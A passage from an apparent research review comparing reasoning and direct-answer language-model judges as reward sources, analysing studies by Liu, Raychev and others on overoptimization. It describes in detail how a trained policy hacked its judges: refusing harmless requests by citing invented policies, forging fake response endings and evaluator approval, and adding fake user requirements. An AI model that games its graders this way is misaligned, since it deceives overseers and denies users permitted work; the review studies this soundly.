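Larger judges generally delayed the fall and raised the peak, which fits what Gao and colleagues found for scalar models. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, likewise found that policies fooled the larger judge in a family less thoroughly.

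Liu and colleagues also tried the usual safeguard, a KL penalty. They trained the Llama policy against the largest direct-answer judge with penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and compared these runs with one that had no penalty. The policy exploited the judge in a similar way at every weight, though they tested only one policy and one judge. A strong enough penalty would stop the exploitation by holding the policy at its starting point, but it would also prevent any improvement.

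### What the reasoning judges rewarded

Policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges also approached the maximum score from their own judge, but this time their gold scores rose too. They rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then much faster. Liu and colleagues took the change of pace as a sign that the policies had discovered an effective strategy.

Their example of that strategy comes from the Llama policy after 1,100 steps of training against the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. A user asks for an essay about personal habits, and the model declines, saying that platform policy forbids it. The model then writes a line that imitates the end of the response, followed by a comment approving of the refusal, as if an evaluator had written it. Finally, it invents a policy that bans exactly what the user asked for and adds more approval.

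In its reasoning about this response, gpt-oss-120b treats the invented policy as real, judges the refusal correct, finds nothing adversarial in the text, and gives a 9. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 responses from the model that wrote this one and found the same strategy throughout.

The judge's instructions already told it to penalize manipulation and marked where the response began and ended. Liu and colleagues then rewrote the instructions several times. They changed the format and content, described this trick, and placed rules in the system message, which gpt-oss-120b had learned to give more authority than other text. The judge still failed to recognize the trick.

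Refusals may have been an especially easy way to win points. Pasch (2025), in *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, found that language-model judges rate refusals on ethical grounds significantly more favourably than human users do, but found no such gap for refusals that cited a technical limitation. A policy that refuses a harmless request and cites an invented rule is probably exploiting this leniency, since the rule gives the judge a reason to favour the refusal.

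It is hard to say how much of the rise in gold scores came from deception. Liu and colleagues attribute the strong performance to adversarial outputs, while Wang more cautiously describes the result as good scores achieved "partly through adversarial outputs". The steep late rise almost certainly came from the deceptive strategy. The slower rise before it could reflect better answers, early versions of the same strategy, or both, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

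Policies trained with the smallest reasoning judge, which has 1.7 billion parameters, reached a higher peak gold score than those trained with the direct-answer judge of the same size. Their gold score then declined, though less severely. Reasoning therefore doesn't prevent overoptimization when the judge is weak enough. This is the only size at which the two kinds of judge can be compared on both the peak and the decline, because gold scores under the larger reasoning judges did not decline.

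### The strategy also worked on a public benchmark

To check whether gpt-oss-120b was the only model that rated such responses highly, Liu and colleagues tested the Llama policy on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with 250 creative-writing prompts and 500 hard prompts, mostly about software and mathematics. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the judge, which compared each response with one from a fixed baseline model, Gemini 2.0 Flash for creative writing and o3-mini for the hard prompts. The scores below include style control, a statistical correction for features such as length and formatting.

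| Model | Creative writing (%) | Hard prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama policy, pairwise 8B reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama policy, pointwise 4B reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6 | 60.6 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4 | 8.2 |

The policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge scored 89.6% in creative writing, level with DeepSeek-R1 and above Gemini 2.5, both far more capable models. On the hard prompts it scored 39.1%, below both of those models but nearly five times the score of Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, a model from the same family with almost nine times as many parameters. The policy never received a verdict from GPT-4.1, the benchmark's judge, during training. The benchmark also used different prompts, and GPT-4.1 compared two responses, whereas the training judge scored one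 at a time.

Reasoning did not protect GPT-4.1 either. On the hard prompts, it had instructions to write its own answer first, then compare both responses with that answer and correct any mistakes. The policy trained against a pairwise judge still scored 86.2% on those prompts.

Two facts limit how far this result generalizes. The evidence of transfer comes from Llama alone, because the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 policies did not reach the same level. Liu and colleagues attribute this to differences between the starting models. Also, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b are both OpenAI models, so they may share weaknesses that other judges lack.

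A test with a judge from another company would have helped. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, notes that the benchmark's official judge is Gemini 2.5, with GPT-4.1 as an alternative. On a fixed set of ordinary answers to the hard prompts, Yorke replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The overall score moved by only 0.18 points, but the result changed on 38.3% of the prompts, compared with about 21% when Yorke ran GPT-4.1 again. Two judges can therefore agree on the average while disagreeing about many individual responses, so text that fools one may not fool the other. However, Yorke's repeated runs moved the overall score by only about one point, so chance variation in the judge can't explain a score near 90%.

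Other evidence suggests that such tricks often do work on different judges. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained policies on school mathematics problems using a judge that never saw the correct answers. Many of the resulting wrong answers also fooled judges from other model families, and a strict ensemble of three families accepted 55% of them. A second judge's approval is therefore weak evidence that an answer is good.

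Researchers had already shown that this kind of benchmark is easy to cheat on purpose. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a fixed reply, unrelated to any of the questions, that scored 83.0 on an earlier version of Arena-Hard. The Llama policy instead learned its strategy through ordinary training against a small judge meant to reward good answers.

### Copying the gold judge's reasoning made the difference

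Liu and colleagues varied the judges to find out which part of the recipe kept the gold scores high. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the gold judge on the static test.

| Judge used to train the policies | Agreement | Gold scores of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-answer, 14B | 87.82 | Severe reward hacking |
| Direct-answer, 14B, with rubrics | 89.72 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 4B, reinforcement learning only | 85.10 | Reward hacking |
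| Reasoning, 8B, reinforcement learning only | 85.99 | Reward hacking |
| Reasoning, 8B, distilled, low effort | 79.88 | Reward hacking, worse than at medium effort |
| Reasoning, 8B, distilled, medium effort | 85.99 | Better than low effort, below high effort on average |
| Reasoning, 4B, distilled, high effort | 85.94 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8B, distilled, high effort | 89.34 | Kept rising |

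In the most informative variation, Liu and colleagues left out distillation and trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone. These judges still reasoned before scoring but had never seen the gold judge's reasoning. Policies exploited them in much the same way as they exploited direct-answer judges. Yet in the static test, leaving out distillation had lowered the 4-billion-parameter judge's agreement by less than one point. Distillation therefore made little difference on ordinary responses but a large one when a policy was training against the judge.

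In the headline comparison, the reasoning judges that kept the gold score up had learned to reason like the gold judge. Writing out reasoning was not enough by itself. Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges also learned without copying a gold judge's reasoning, and direct-answer judges usually trained better policies than they did.

Liu and colleagues used Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge without fine-tuning it. The policies soon scored higher with this judge, but they showed only limited improvement under the gold judge.

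To test whether a direct-answer judge could use the gold judge's knowledge in another form, Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b write a rubric for each prompt, a list of specific points to check. They gave it to a direct-answer judge during both the judge's own training and the policy's. The rubrics raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement from 41.73 to 60.90 without fine-tuning, and from 87.82 to 89.72 with it. The fine-tuned judge with rubrics scored slightly above the best reasoning judge, but the policies still exploited it.

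The gold judge writes the rubric after seeing the prompt but not the response, so the rubric can list what a good essay needs but can't cover every trick in a response that contains no essay. In principle, a distilled judge can react to what the policy wrote, as the gold judge would. This may be why distillation worked better, but the experiment doesn't test that.

The length of the reasoning also seemed to matter. Liu and colleagues had the gold judge reason at low, medium and high effort, and trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on each kind of reasoning. These judges wrote an average of 43, 200 and 982 tokens, respectively. Policies trained against the low-effort judge reached high proxy scores sooner and showed more reward hacking. Policies trained against the medium-effort judge were stronger, most clearly when they started from Qwen2.5, but on average they were weaker than those trained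 against the high-effort judge.

The high-effort judge had other advantages besides longer reasoning, though. It agreed with the gold judge more often than the low-effort judge did (89.34 against 79.88). It also had more training data, because Liu and colleagues kept only the 125,000 low-effort examples whose scores matched the high-effort ones. So the benefit could come from longer reasoning, greater accuracy, or more data. Accuracy can't be the whole explanation across these experiments, since the medium-effort judge and the 8-billion-parameter judge trained without distillation both scored 85.99 for agreement with the gold judge.

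### Pairwise judges gave the same ranking

All of these judges were pointwise. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 8-billion-parameter pairwise judges and the Llama policy. The policy wrote several responses to each prompt, and each response's reward was the share of the others it beat. For example, a response that beat five of the other seven got a reward of 5/7, or about 0.71.

Eight responses need eight pointwise scores but 28 pairwise comparisons, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size. Training with pairwise comparisons took roughly six times as long on the same hardware, so Liu and colleagues did not run it on a larger scale.

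The average reward within a group is always one half, however good or bad the responses are, so it can't show whether the policy is improving. Progress was therefore tracked by comparing the policy's responses with those of GPT-4o, a fixed baseline. On the static test, the fine-tuned reasoning judge matched the gold judge's choice 94.8% of the time and the direct-answer judge 90.0%. The gold judge rated the policy trained against the reasoning judge well, while the policy trained against the direct-answer judge ended in severe reward hacking.

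The successful policy had again learned to manipulate its judge, but by a somewhat different method. It wrote text that imitated the end of a document and repeatedly praised its own response. It also added requirements to the user's request that its own response met and the competing response might not. In an example that Liu and colleagues analysed, GPT-4.1 treated these requirements as the user's own and marked the competing response down.

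Without style control, this policy scored 99.2% in creative writing and 97.2% on the hard prompts, higher than any of Liu and colleagues' 28 comparison models. The next best, o3, scored 89.3% and 80.8%. Correcting for style removed some of the unearned advantage and put the policy just below o3 on both sets, but the 8-billion-parameter model still appeared roughly equal to one of the strongest models of early 2025.

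The change of method suggests that the policy adapts to how it is judged. A pointwise judge can give a refusal full marks if it concludes that a rule forbids the task. A pairwise judge also compares the refusal with an alternative that may have done the task, so the policy benefits from making the alternative look deficient. This is only a plausible reading, because the pairwise experiment had just one policy.

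### What "better" can mean when the gold judge is fooled

The experiment has two levels of approximation. The training judge stands in for the gold judge, and the gold judge stands in for what people would think of the answers. Write P for the training judge's score, G for the gold judge's score, and H for the score that a careful human reader would give. Then

P − H = (P − G) + (G − H)

The left side is the total amount by which the training judge overrates an answer. The experiment can measure the first term on the right but not the second.

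Suppose, with invented numbers, that two policies both write nearly useless answers that deserve a 1, and that their training judges give both a 9. The gold judge gives the first policy a 2 and the second a 9. Each training score is 8 points too high. The gap between the training and gold scores accounts for 7 of those points for the first policy and none for the second, and the gold judge's own error accounts for the rest. The gold curve therefore shows severe overoptimization for the first policy and none for the second, although a reader would find their answers equally bad.

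Late in training, the policy was probably overoptimized in the usual sense, meaning that its score kept rising after the score had stopped tracking quality. Liu and colleagues report no human ratings, but nobody who asked for an essay would be satisfied with a refusal based on a rule that doesn't exist. The gold judge's scores didn't reveal this because the gold judge had the same weakness as the training judge.

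Distillation may have helped create that shared weakness. Liu and colleagues conclude that supervising a judge's reasoning, as well as its final score, can be critical. A judge trained this way may learn how the gold judge weighs evidence and so score unfamiliar responses more faithfully. But a faithful copy also reproduces the gold judge's mistakes. If the small judge has learned from the gold judge to accept an invented policy as real, a model that learns to fool the small judge this way will also fool the gold judge. Both effects raise the gold score, and the ablations can't separate them. Distilling the reasoning of a different strong model, while keeping gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge, would have helped separate them.

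Under heavy optimization, the distilled reasoning judges still stayed close to the gold judge they had learned from, while the direct-answer judges did not, even when they had more parameters and similar static accuracy. This would be valuable if the gold judge were sound. But distillation needs a gold judge whose reasoning a smaller model can copy. Human raters normally supply only a preference or a score, so in practice the gold judge will usually be another language model, with exploitable weaknesses of its own.

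The reasoning judges also made the failure harder to notice. Under a direct-answer judge, the gold score falls, so a developer knows to stop and go back to an earlier checkpoint. Under the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, a developer going by the gold score would choose the latest checkpoint, where the Llama policy was refusing requests it could have answered. A public benchmark with a different judge would have seemed to confirm that choice. Liu and colleagues discovered the problem by reading the responses.

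## Why did a second controlled study rank them the other way?

In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, direct-answer judges usually trained better policies than reasoning judges did, even though the reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test. The design differs from Liu and colleagues' in almost every respect, so the reversal cannot be attributed to a single cause. Two explanations fit both sets of results. The first is that Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges only on whether the verdicts were right, which also produced easily exploited judges for Liu and colleagues. The second is that a gold judge may favour policies trained by judges that work the way it does. Liu and colleagues, who found that reasoning judges did better, used a gold judge that reasoned, while Raychev and colleagues used one that answered directly. Experiments partly support the first explanation.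 The second is an inference from comparing the two papers, neither of which tests it.

### A gold judge built from Reddit votes

The policies in this study wrote short stories. Stories can't be checked against a correct answer, so Raychev and colleagues based their gold judge on votes from *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025). This dataset draws on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users answer a prompt with a story and vote on one another's work. Each example pairs two stories written for the same prompt and treats the one with more votes as better.

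Votes depend on more than quality, so Fein and colleagues filtered the pairs. They dropped stories with fewer than ten votes and pairs whose vote counts differed by less than 25%. They kept a pair only if the story with more votes appeared later, because an older story has had longer to collect votes. The longer story won in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

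Raychev and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 21,000 of these pairs to make the gold judge. It picks the better story without writing out its reasoning, which kept grading costs down. On 1,000 pairs outside its training set, it picked the story with more votes 79% of the time.

The gold judge then labelled about 21,800 other pairs of human-written stories, and smaller Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters learned from those labels. The direct-answer judges learned to predict the gold judge's choice through supervised fine-tuning. The reasoning judges learned through GRPO, writing eight analyses of each pair and earning a reward for every analysis that ended in the gold judge's choice. They had no reasoning to copy, because the gold judge doesn't write any.

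The GRPO reward also included a bonus for choosing the right story in both orders of presentation, but it had almost no effect. The bonus doubled the reward of every correct analysis in a group, and GRPO cancels that scaling when it normalizes rewards within the group.

Raychev and colleagues then used online DPO to train Qwen3 policies with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters for about 460 steps. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for each of 192 prompts, and the judge chose one from each pair. Every ten steps, they saved a snapshot of the policy's stories on a fixed set of 1,000 prompts, for the gold judge to compare with stories from other snapshots.

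To turn these comparisons into Elo ratings, they gave each snapshot a number R, chosen so that the formula

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_j − R_i) / 400))

fits the gold judge's verdicts as closely as possible. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 400 points about 91%.

Ratings from separate fits are not comparable. The main results come from a single fit that covers all the matched runs, and a smaller fit compares trained judges with off-the-shelf ones.

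### The more accurate judges usually trained worse policies

Reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than direct-answer judges at every size. GRPO raised the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge from 60.0% to 83.2%, whereas imitating the reasoning of an ordinary Qwen3-32B raised it only to 64.7%.

That may explain why Fein and colleagues had found the opposite on the same kind of story. Their direct-answer judges matched the votes up to 78% of the time, while their reasoning judges, which had learned by imitating explanations written by GPT-4.1, matched them 72% of the time. So reasoning doesn't always make a judge of fiction less accurate, and how the judge learned to reason probably matters a good deal.

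The ranking reversed when the judges were used to train policies. In seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the direct-answer judge reached the higher peak gold rating. A positive gap in the table means that the direct-answer judge's policy had the higher gold rating.

| Policy size | Judge size | Gap in peak Elo (95% interval) | Gap in average of five best snapshots (95% interval) |
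|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) | −19 (−59 to 25) |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 (43 to 176) | +94 (48 to 134) |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 (−32 to 104) | +24 (−2 to 65) |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 (104 to 239) | +159 (133 to 214) |
| 4B | 4B | +135 (49 to 241) | +141 (93 to 189) |
| 4B | 8B | +41 (−67 to 143) | +25 (−18 to 88) |
| 4B | 14B | +269 (128 to 488) | +193 (134 to 257) |
| 8B | 4B | +302 (158 to 573) | +243 (189 to 343) |

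The average gap in peak rating is 126 points, which corresponds to winning about two comparisons in three. Five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero. But Raychev and colleagues computed the intervals by resampling the recorded comparisons, so the intervals reflect how much the ratings depend on which comparisons went into the fit, not how much they would change if the policies were trained again. Each setting has only one run per judge type. Half of the settings use 4-billion-parameter judges, and if the reasoning judge of that size happened to turn out badly, it would have lowered the results in all four.

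The gap grows with the size of the policy. With 4-billion-parameter judges, it is −35 points for the smallest policy, then 113, 135 and 302 as the policies get larger. The timing of the peaks fits this pattern. Under the reasoning judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of the run, the 4-billion-parameter policy near step 320, and the 8-billion-parameter policy near step 130. Under the direct-answer judge of the same size, the largest policy kept improving until step 450.

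Larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses faster. This could be consistent with the finding by Gao and colleagues that policies of different sizes reached their best gold score at nearly the same KL divergence, if larger policies cover that divergence in fewer steps. The KL records from this study can't settle the matter, because some were smoothed before they were saved, and Raychev and colleagues advise against reading precise distances from them.

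Policies also ended further below their best rating under reasoning judges, by an average of 130 points, compared with 60 under direct-answer judges. The clearest case of overoptimization is the policy from the smaller fit whose gold rating fell from 803 to 501 between steps 320 and 460, while the rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972. The policy and its reasoning judge had 4 billion parameters each.

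The size of these falls is uncertain, though, because ratings can change a lot between snapshots. At step 450, the policy trained with an off-the-shelf reasoning judge was rated 414 against this one's 577, but by step 460 it was ahead. A fall measured from the best snapshot to the last includes a lot of this noise. Averaging over eight runs reduces the noise, but the figures of 130 and 60 are still better evidence that the falls differ than of how much they differ.

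### Larger judges, and judges that stopped training early

Training with a larger judge generally produced a better policy, even when the judge was already bigger than the policy. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, direct-answer judges of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters led to peaks of 1,488, 1,549 and 1,719. Increasing the size of reasoning judges helped less consistently. The policy peaked at 1,507 with the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge but only 1,451 with the 14-billion-parameter one, lower than with the 4-billion-parameter direct-answer judge.

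Raychev and colleagues summarized the pattern by fitting the average of each run's five best ratings to the logarithms of policy and judge size. Doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 points for direct-answer judges and 116 for reasoning judges. Doubling the policy's size was associated with a gain of 176 points under direct-answer judges and 119 under reasoning judges. The fit is close, but with six coefficients for sixteen runs, it is a poor basis for predicting other runs.

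The better way to split a fixed number of parameters between policy and judge also depended on the type of judge. With a direct-answer judge, an 8-billion-parameter policy and a 4-billion-parameter judge averaged 1,645 over the policy's five best snapshots, against 1,513 with the sizes swapped. With a reasoning judge, the smaller policy and larger judge did better, at 1,488 against 1,402. This may be because the larger policy was too good at exploiting the smaller reasoning judge.

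Accuracy was an unreliable guide to policy quality even among reasoning judges. Raychev and colleagues saved the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at seven points during training, as its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3%, and trained a policy against each version. By the gold rating, the version saved at step 250 (79.2% accuracy) produced a better policy than the final, most accurate version, saved at step 300. These runs used 40,000 prompts instead of the 90,000 in the main experiment, and a difference between two single runs could be luck. Accuracy measures only how many comparisons a judge gets right, but what the policy learns also depends on which comparisons the judge gets wrong.

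### How much do the gold ratings say about the stories?

Some sets of highly rated stories were very repetitive. When the policy and the direct-answer judge had 4 billion parameters each, 94% of the stories at the peak opened with the same line. These stories also repeated lines more often than those from the matching reasoning run. The gold judge compares only two stories at a time, so it can't detect that a policy begins nearly every story the same way, though a person who used the model twice would notice.

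Raychev and colleagues also tried a second judge, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a much larger model from the same family. It compared stories from the 4-billion-parameter policies, using each policy's snapshot with the highest gold rating and 40 prompts per setting. It picked the direct-answer side in 17 of 40 comparisons when the judges used in training had 4 billion parameters, and in 25 of 40 when they had 14 billion. The total is 42 of 80, or 52.5% (95% interval 42% to 63%), which Raychev and colleagues call inconclusive.

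It looks even weaker compared with what the gold ratings predict. Gaps of 135 and 269 points correspond to winning about 69% and 82% of comparisons, or about 60 of the 80 in total. Chance could account for part of the shortfall. So could the choice of snapshots, because picking the one with the highest gold rating tends to pick one that the gold judge overrates. The second judge also had different instructions, which included considering coherence, originality and other qualities.

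Agreement from this second judge would have been weak confirmation anyway. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language-model judges make the same mistakes, and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. A standard formula for the number of independent judges that would carry the same information gives

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

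The second judge was another Qwen3 model answering directly, so it probably shares more of the gold judge's preferences than an arbitrary model would. Its lack of clear agreement with the gold judge is therefore more informative than agreement would have been.

No human readers rated the policies' stories, but Fein and colleagues did run a human study of a similar judge, a scalar reward model trained on the Reddit votes. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst for each prompt. The 46 crowdworkers preferred its best story 57% of the time and its worst 41%. On human-written stories, the same reward model had agreed with the votes 78% of the time. The 78% and 57% aren't strictly comparable, because votes combine many readers' opinions and the 57% counts individual choices. But GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o hadn't been trained against this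 reward model. A gold judge trained on votes could easily do worse on stories from a policy trained against a close imitation of it.

Language-model judges can also exaggerate a real but modest difference between two models' fiction. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), an ensemble of judges preferred one model's stories to another's 98.3% of the time, while human readers did so 58.0% of the time. A large gap in gold rating could likewise correspond to little or no difference for readers.

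Raychev and colleagues reconstructed part of the experiment from stored files, and for some runs they could not confirm whether the limit on story length was 2,048 or 1,500 tokens. If the limit differed between two matched runs, the difference could have affected their ratings.

### The two experiments side by side

| | Liu and colleagues | Raychev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | General instructions | Short stories |
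| Gold judge | gpt-oss-120b, reasons before answering | Qwen3-32B trained on Reddit votes, answers directly |
| Form of gold verdict | Score from 0 to 9 in the main experiments | Choice between two stories |
| Training of direct-answer judges | Supervised, on gold scores | Supervised, on gold choices |
| Training of reasoning judges | Imitation of the gold judge's reasoning, then GRPO | GRPO alone |
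| Policies | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B | Qwen3, 0.6B to 8B |
| Policy training | GRPO, groups of eight | Online DPO, pairs |
| Length of policy training | Up to 1,200 steps | About 460 steps |
| Better judges by gold score | Reasoning | Direct-answer, in seven of eight settings |

In principle, the ranking could depend on whether the gold verdict is a score or a choice between two answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that judges often score one answer higher and then choose the other in a direct comparison. But Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment with pairwise judges and got the same ranking, so the switch from scores to choices is unlikely to have caused the reversal by itself.

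The difference in training length is harder to rule out as an explanation. In 460 steps, a policy in the story experiment wrote about 177,000 stories. Liu and colleagues' policies wrote at least 1,024 responses per step, or roughly four times as many in total by step 700, the earliest that their gold scores began to climb steeply. The policies in the story experiment may have stopped training long before they could find anything like the fake refusals that fooled gpt-oss-120b. Direct-answer judges might also have fared worse in longer runs, since most of their best results came close to the end.

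A longer run might have brought the direct-answer policies down too, but the shorter runs can't explain why the reasoning judges did badly. With a reasoning judge, the largest policy was already past its peak at about step 130, whereas gold scores under Liu and colleagues' distilled judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters never fell in 1,200 steps.

The task might explain part of the reversed ranking. Checking whether a response follows an instruction involves steps that a judge can write down, but deciding which of two stories is more moving may not involve such steps. However, the reasoning judges were better at predicting the gold judge's choice between human-written stories. If reasoning is unsuited to judging fiction, the harm appeared only once a policy was writing the stories.

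The studies also used different policy-training algorithms, which could account for some of the disagreement. Nobody has tested this by training policies with both GRPO and online DPO against the same direct-answer and reasoning judges.

### Reasoning judges that learn only from verdicts

When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without distillation, policies exploited them too. All the specially trained reasoning judges in the main story experiment learned that way. In both studies, reasoning judges that learned only from the correctness of their verdicts were accurate on a fixed test but disappointing as a source of reward.

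A judge rewarded only for correct verdicts can reach them through unsound reasoning. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a prompt asks for short advertisements of at most 100 characters, and one response labels its advertisements as under 100 characters. OpenAI's o3-mini and the stronger o3 both correctly preferred that response, but o3-mini cited the label, while o3 checked the actual lengths. A policy trained against a judge that reasons like o3-mini could earn a reward by adding the label to advertisements of any length.

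Wang and colleagues then tested how training changes the reasons a judge gives. They trained Qwen3 judges with GRPO under two different rewards. The first depended only on whether the verdict was right. The second multiplied this by a measure of how well the judge's reasons matched those of human experts, so a right verdict with the wrong reasons received little reward. They tracked the share of the experts' reasons that the judge also listed.

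| Judge | Experts' reasons found, general tasks (%) | Experts' reasons found, creative writing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.1 | 23.9 |
| Reward for verdict only | 21.1 | 16.8 |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 37.2 | 25.3 |

Training on verdicts alone made the judge's reasons worse, especially in creative writing. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% before training to 62% afterwards, which suggests that the judge often chose a winner first and then generated praise to justify the choice.

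The difference between the judges also appeared in the policies trained with them. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a policy that started at 41.1 reached 62.0 with the judge that learned from verdicts alone and 69.1 with the judge that also learned from reasons. On the hard prompts, the scores were 19.1 and 21.2, with overlapping error margins. This supports the idea that verdict-only training weakens a reasoning judge, but the comparison has two weaknesses. The judge that learned from reasons was also more accurate on fixed tests, averaging 84.6% against 80.3%. The policy scores also come from a language-model judge, on the benchmark that Liu and colleagues' policy had exploited with fake refusals.

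The intermediate judges in the story experiment also fit this account. Between steps 250 and 300, the reasoning judge became more accurate but produced worse policies, as we would expect if its last gains in accuracy came from shortcuts. Most of the judge's training still helped, since policies trained with the fully trained judge reached a much higher peak than those trained with the same model off the shelf.

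Verdict-only training can explain why reasoning lost its advantage, but it does less to explain why direct-answer judges did better. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, reasoning judges without distillation were about as bad as direct-answer judges, while in the story experiment they were usually worse. Verdict-only training also doesn't explain why direct-answer judges did fairly well on stories when every direct-answer judge in the other experiment led to severe reward hacking.

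### Does a gold judge favour judges like itself?

In each experiment, the more successful type of judge had the same format as the gold judge. Neither paper tests whether this caused the result, but it plausibly could have, because a gold judge may share more mistakes with training judges of its own format. Exploiting a shared mistake raises both judges' scores, as the fake refusals showed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a policy could learn any of 100 tricks, none of which makes a story better. The gold judge rewards 20 of them, and each of two training judges rewards 30. One training judge resembles the gold judge, and the two reward 15 of the same tricks. The other training judge's errors are independent of the gold judge's, so the overlap is only about 6. If a policy learns one of its training judge's 30 tricks at random, the chance that the gold judge also rewards it is 50% in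 the first case and 20% in the second. The two training judges are equally easy to exploit, and neither policy's trick improves the stories, but the gold score makes the similar judge look much better.

Other work shows that judges do reward mistakes they share. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine language models mark answers to difficult questions without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the analysis controlled for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was ten percentage points more accurate than Qwen2.5-7B. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that judges overrated models weaker than themselves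 because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too.

These studies concern similarity between a judge and the model it scores. To extend the result to two judges, we must also assume that a policy picks up the preferences of the judge that trained it. That seems likely, since the training is meant to do this, but the size of the effect is unknown.

Format can change a model's verdicts. When Jayarao and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on difficult chat comparisons, it was right 60.1% of the time when it answered directly and 78.8% of the time when it reasoned first. The two modes must have disagreed on at least 18.7% of the comparisons, even though they used the same weights. A direct-answer gold judge and a reasoning judge trained on its labels could therefore have quite different weaknesses.

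Raychev and colleagues offer a related hypothesis, which they leave open. On stories unlike those in its training data, a fine-tuned judge may fall back on the original model's preferences. The gold judge and the direct-answer judges all started as Qwen3 models answering directly, so they might fall back on similar preferences. Part of the direct-answer advantage would then come from that shared starting point. Raychev and colleagues propose comparing the gold judge with the original Qwen3-32B on human-written stories and on stories from early and late in policy training, to see whether the two agree more as the stories become less familiar.

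There is also evidence against a simple effect of format. Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges without distillation had the same format as their gold judge, and policies still exploited them. In the story experiment, the off-the-shelf reasoning judge did better than the direct-answer one under the same direct-answer gold judge, with peaks of 542 and 476 points. The direct-answer judge moved ahead only after training, by 961 to 803. The larger Qwen3 model that served as the second judge also answered directly, but it showed no clear preference for the direct-answer side.

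Judges with very different formats can also share mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language-model judges with decision models, which are cheaper and faster, and found that the two made correlated errors.

Despite these objections, a narrower version of the idea is still possible. The successful judges may have resembled the gold judge in how they reached a verdict, with format only part of the resemblance. Liu and colleagues' distilled judges imitated the gold judge's reasoning. The direct-answer judges in the story experiment came from the same model family as their gold judge, were trained by the same supervised method, and gave the same kind of one-word verdict, so each was close to a small copy of it. On this view the two explanations overlap, because distillation may both improve a judge's reasoning and make it more like the gold judge.

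An experiment could separate these explanations by changing only the gold judge's format. Researchers would train a second gold judge from the same Qwen3-32B on the same Reddit votes, but have it reason before choosing. Both gold judges would label the same pairs of stories, and researchers would train direct-answer and reasoning judges on each set of labels, again giving the reasoning judges only the verdicts. Both gold judges would then grade all the resulting policies. If each gold judge favoured policies trained by judges of its own format, the original ranking would depend heavily on the choice of gold judge. If direct-answer judges won under both, the reasoning judges' weakness would more likely come from how they learned. Human readers would still have to compare a sample of the stories without knowing which judge had trained which policy, because two gold judges built from the same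 model and votes could agree and both be wrong.

An easier first step would be to have the reasoning gold judge and some human readers grade the stories that the existing policies have already written. If the direct-answer advantage disappeared under the reasoning judge but not among the readers, the reasoning judge would be biased. If it disappeared under both, the advantage probably came from the original gold judge.

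## When answers can be checked, which kind of verifier gets exploited?

In experiments on mathematics, policies exploited some verifiers that write out reasoning before their verdict, but no policy exploited xVerify, which only writes "Correct" or "Incorrect". Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, therefore recommended verifiers that don't reason. But another reasoning verifier was not exploited in the same training, and xVerify had learned from more varied examples than the verifier that failed, which weakens the evidence for this advice. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer a better predictor, which multiplies how often the policy writes a particular kind of bad answer by how often the verifier accepts it. In the 12 of 36 main runs where policies exploited their verifiers, they always started with the kind of answer for which this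 product was highest.

### A gold reference that is harder to fool

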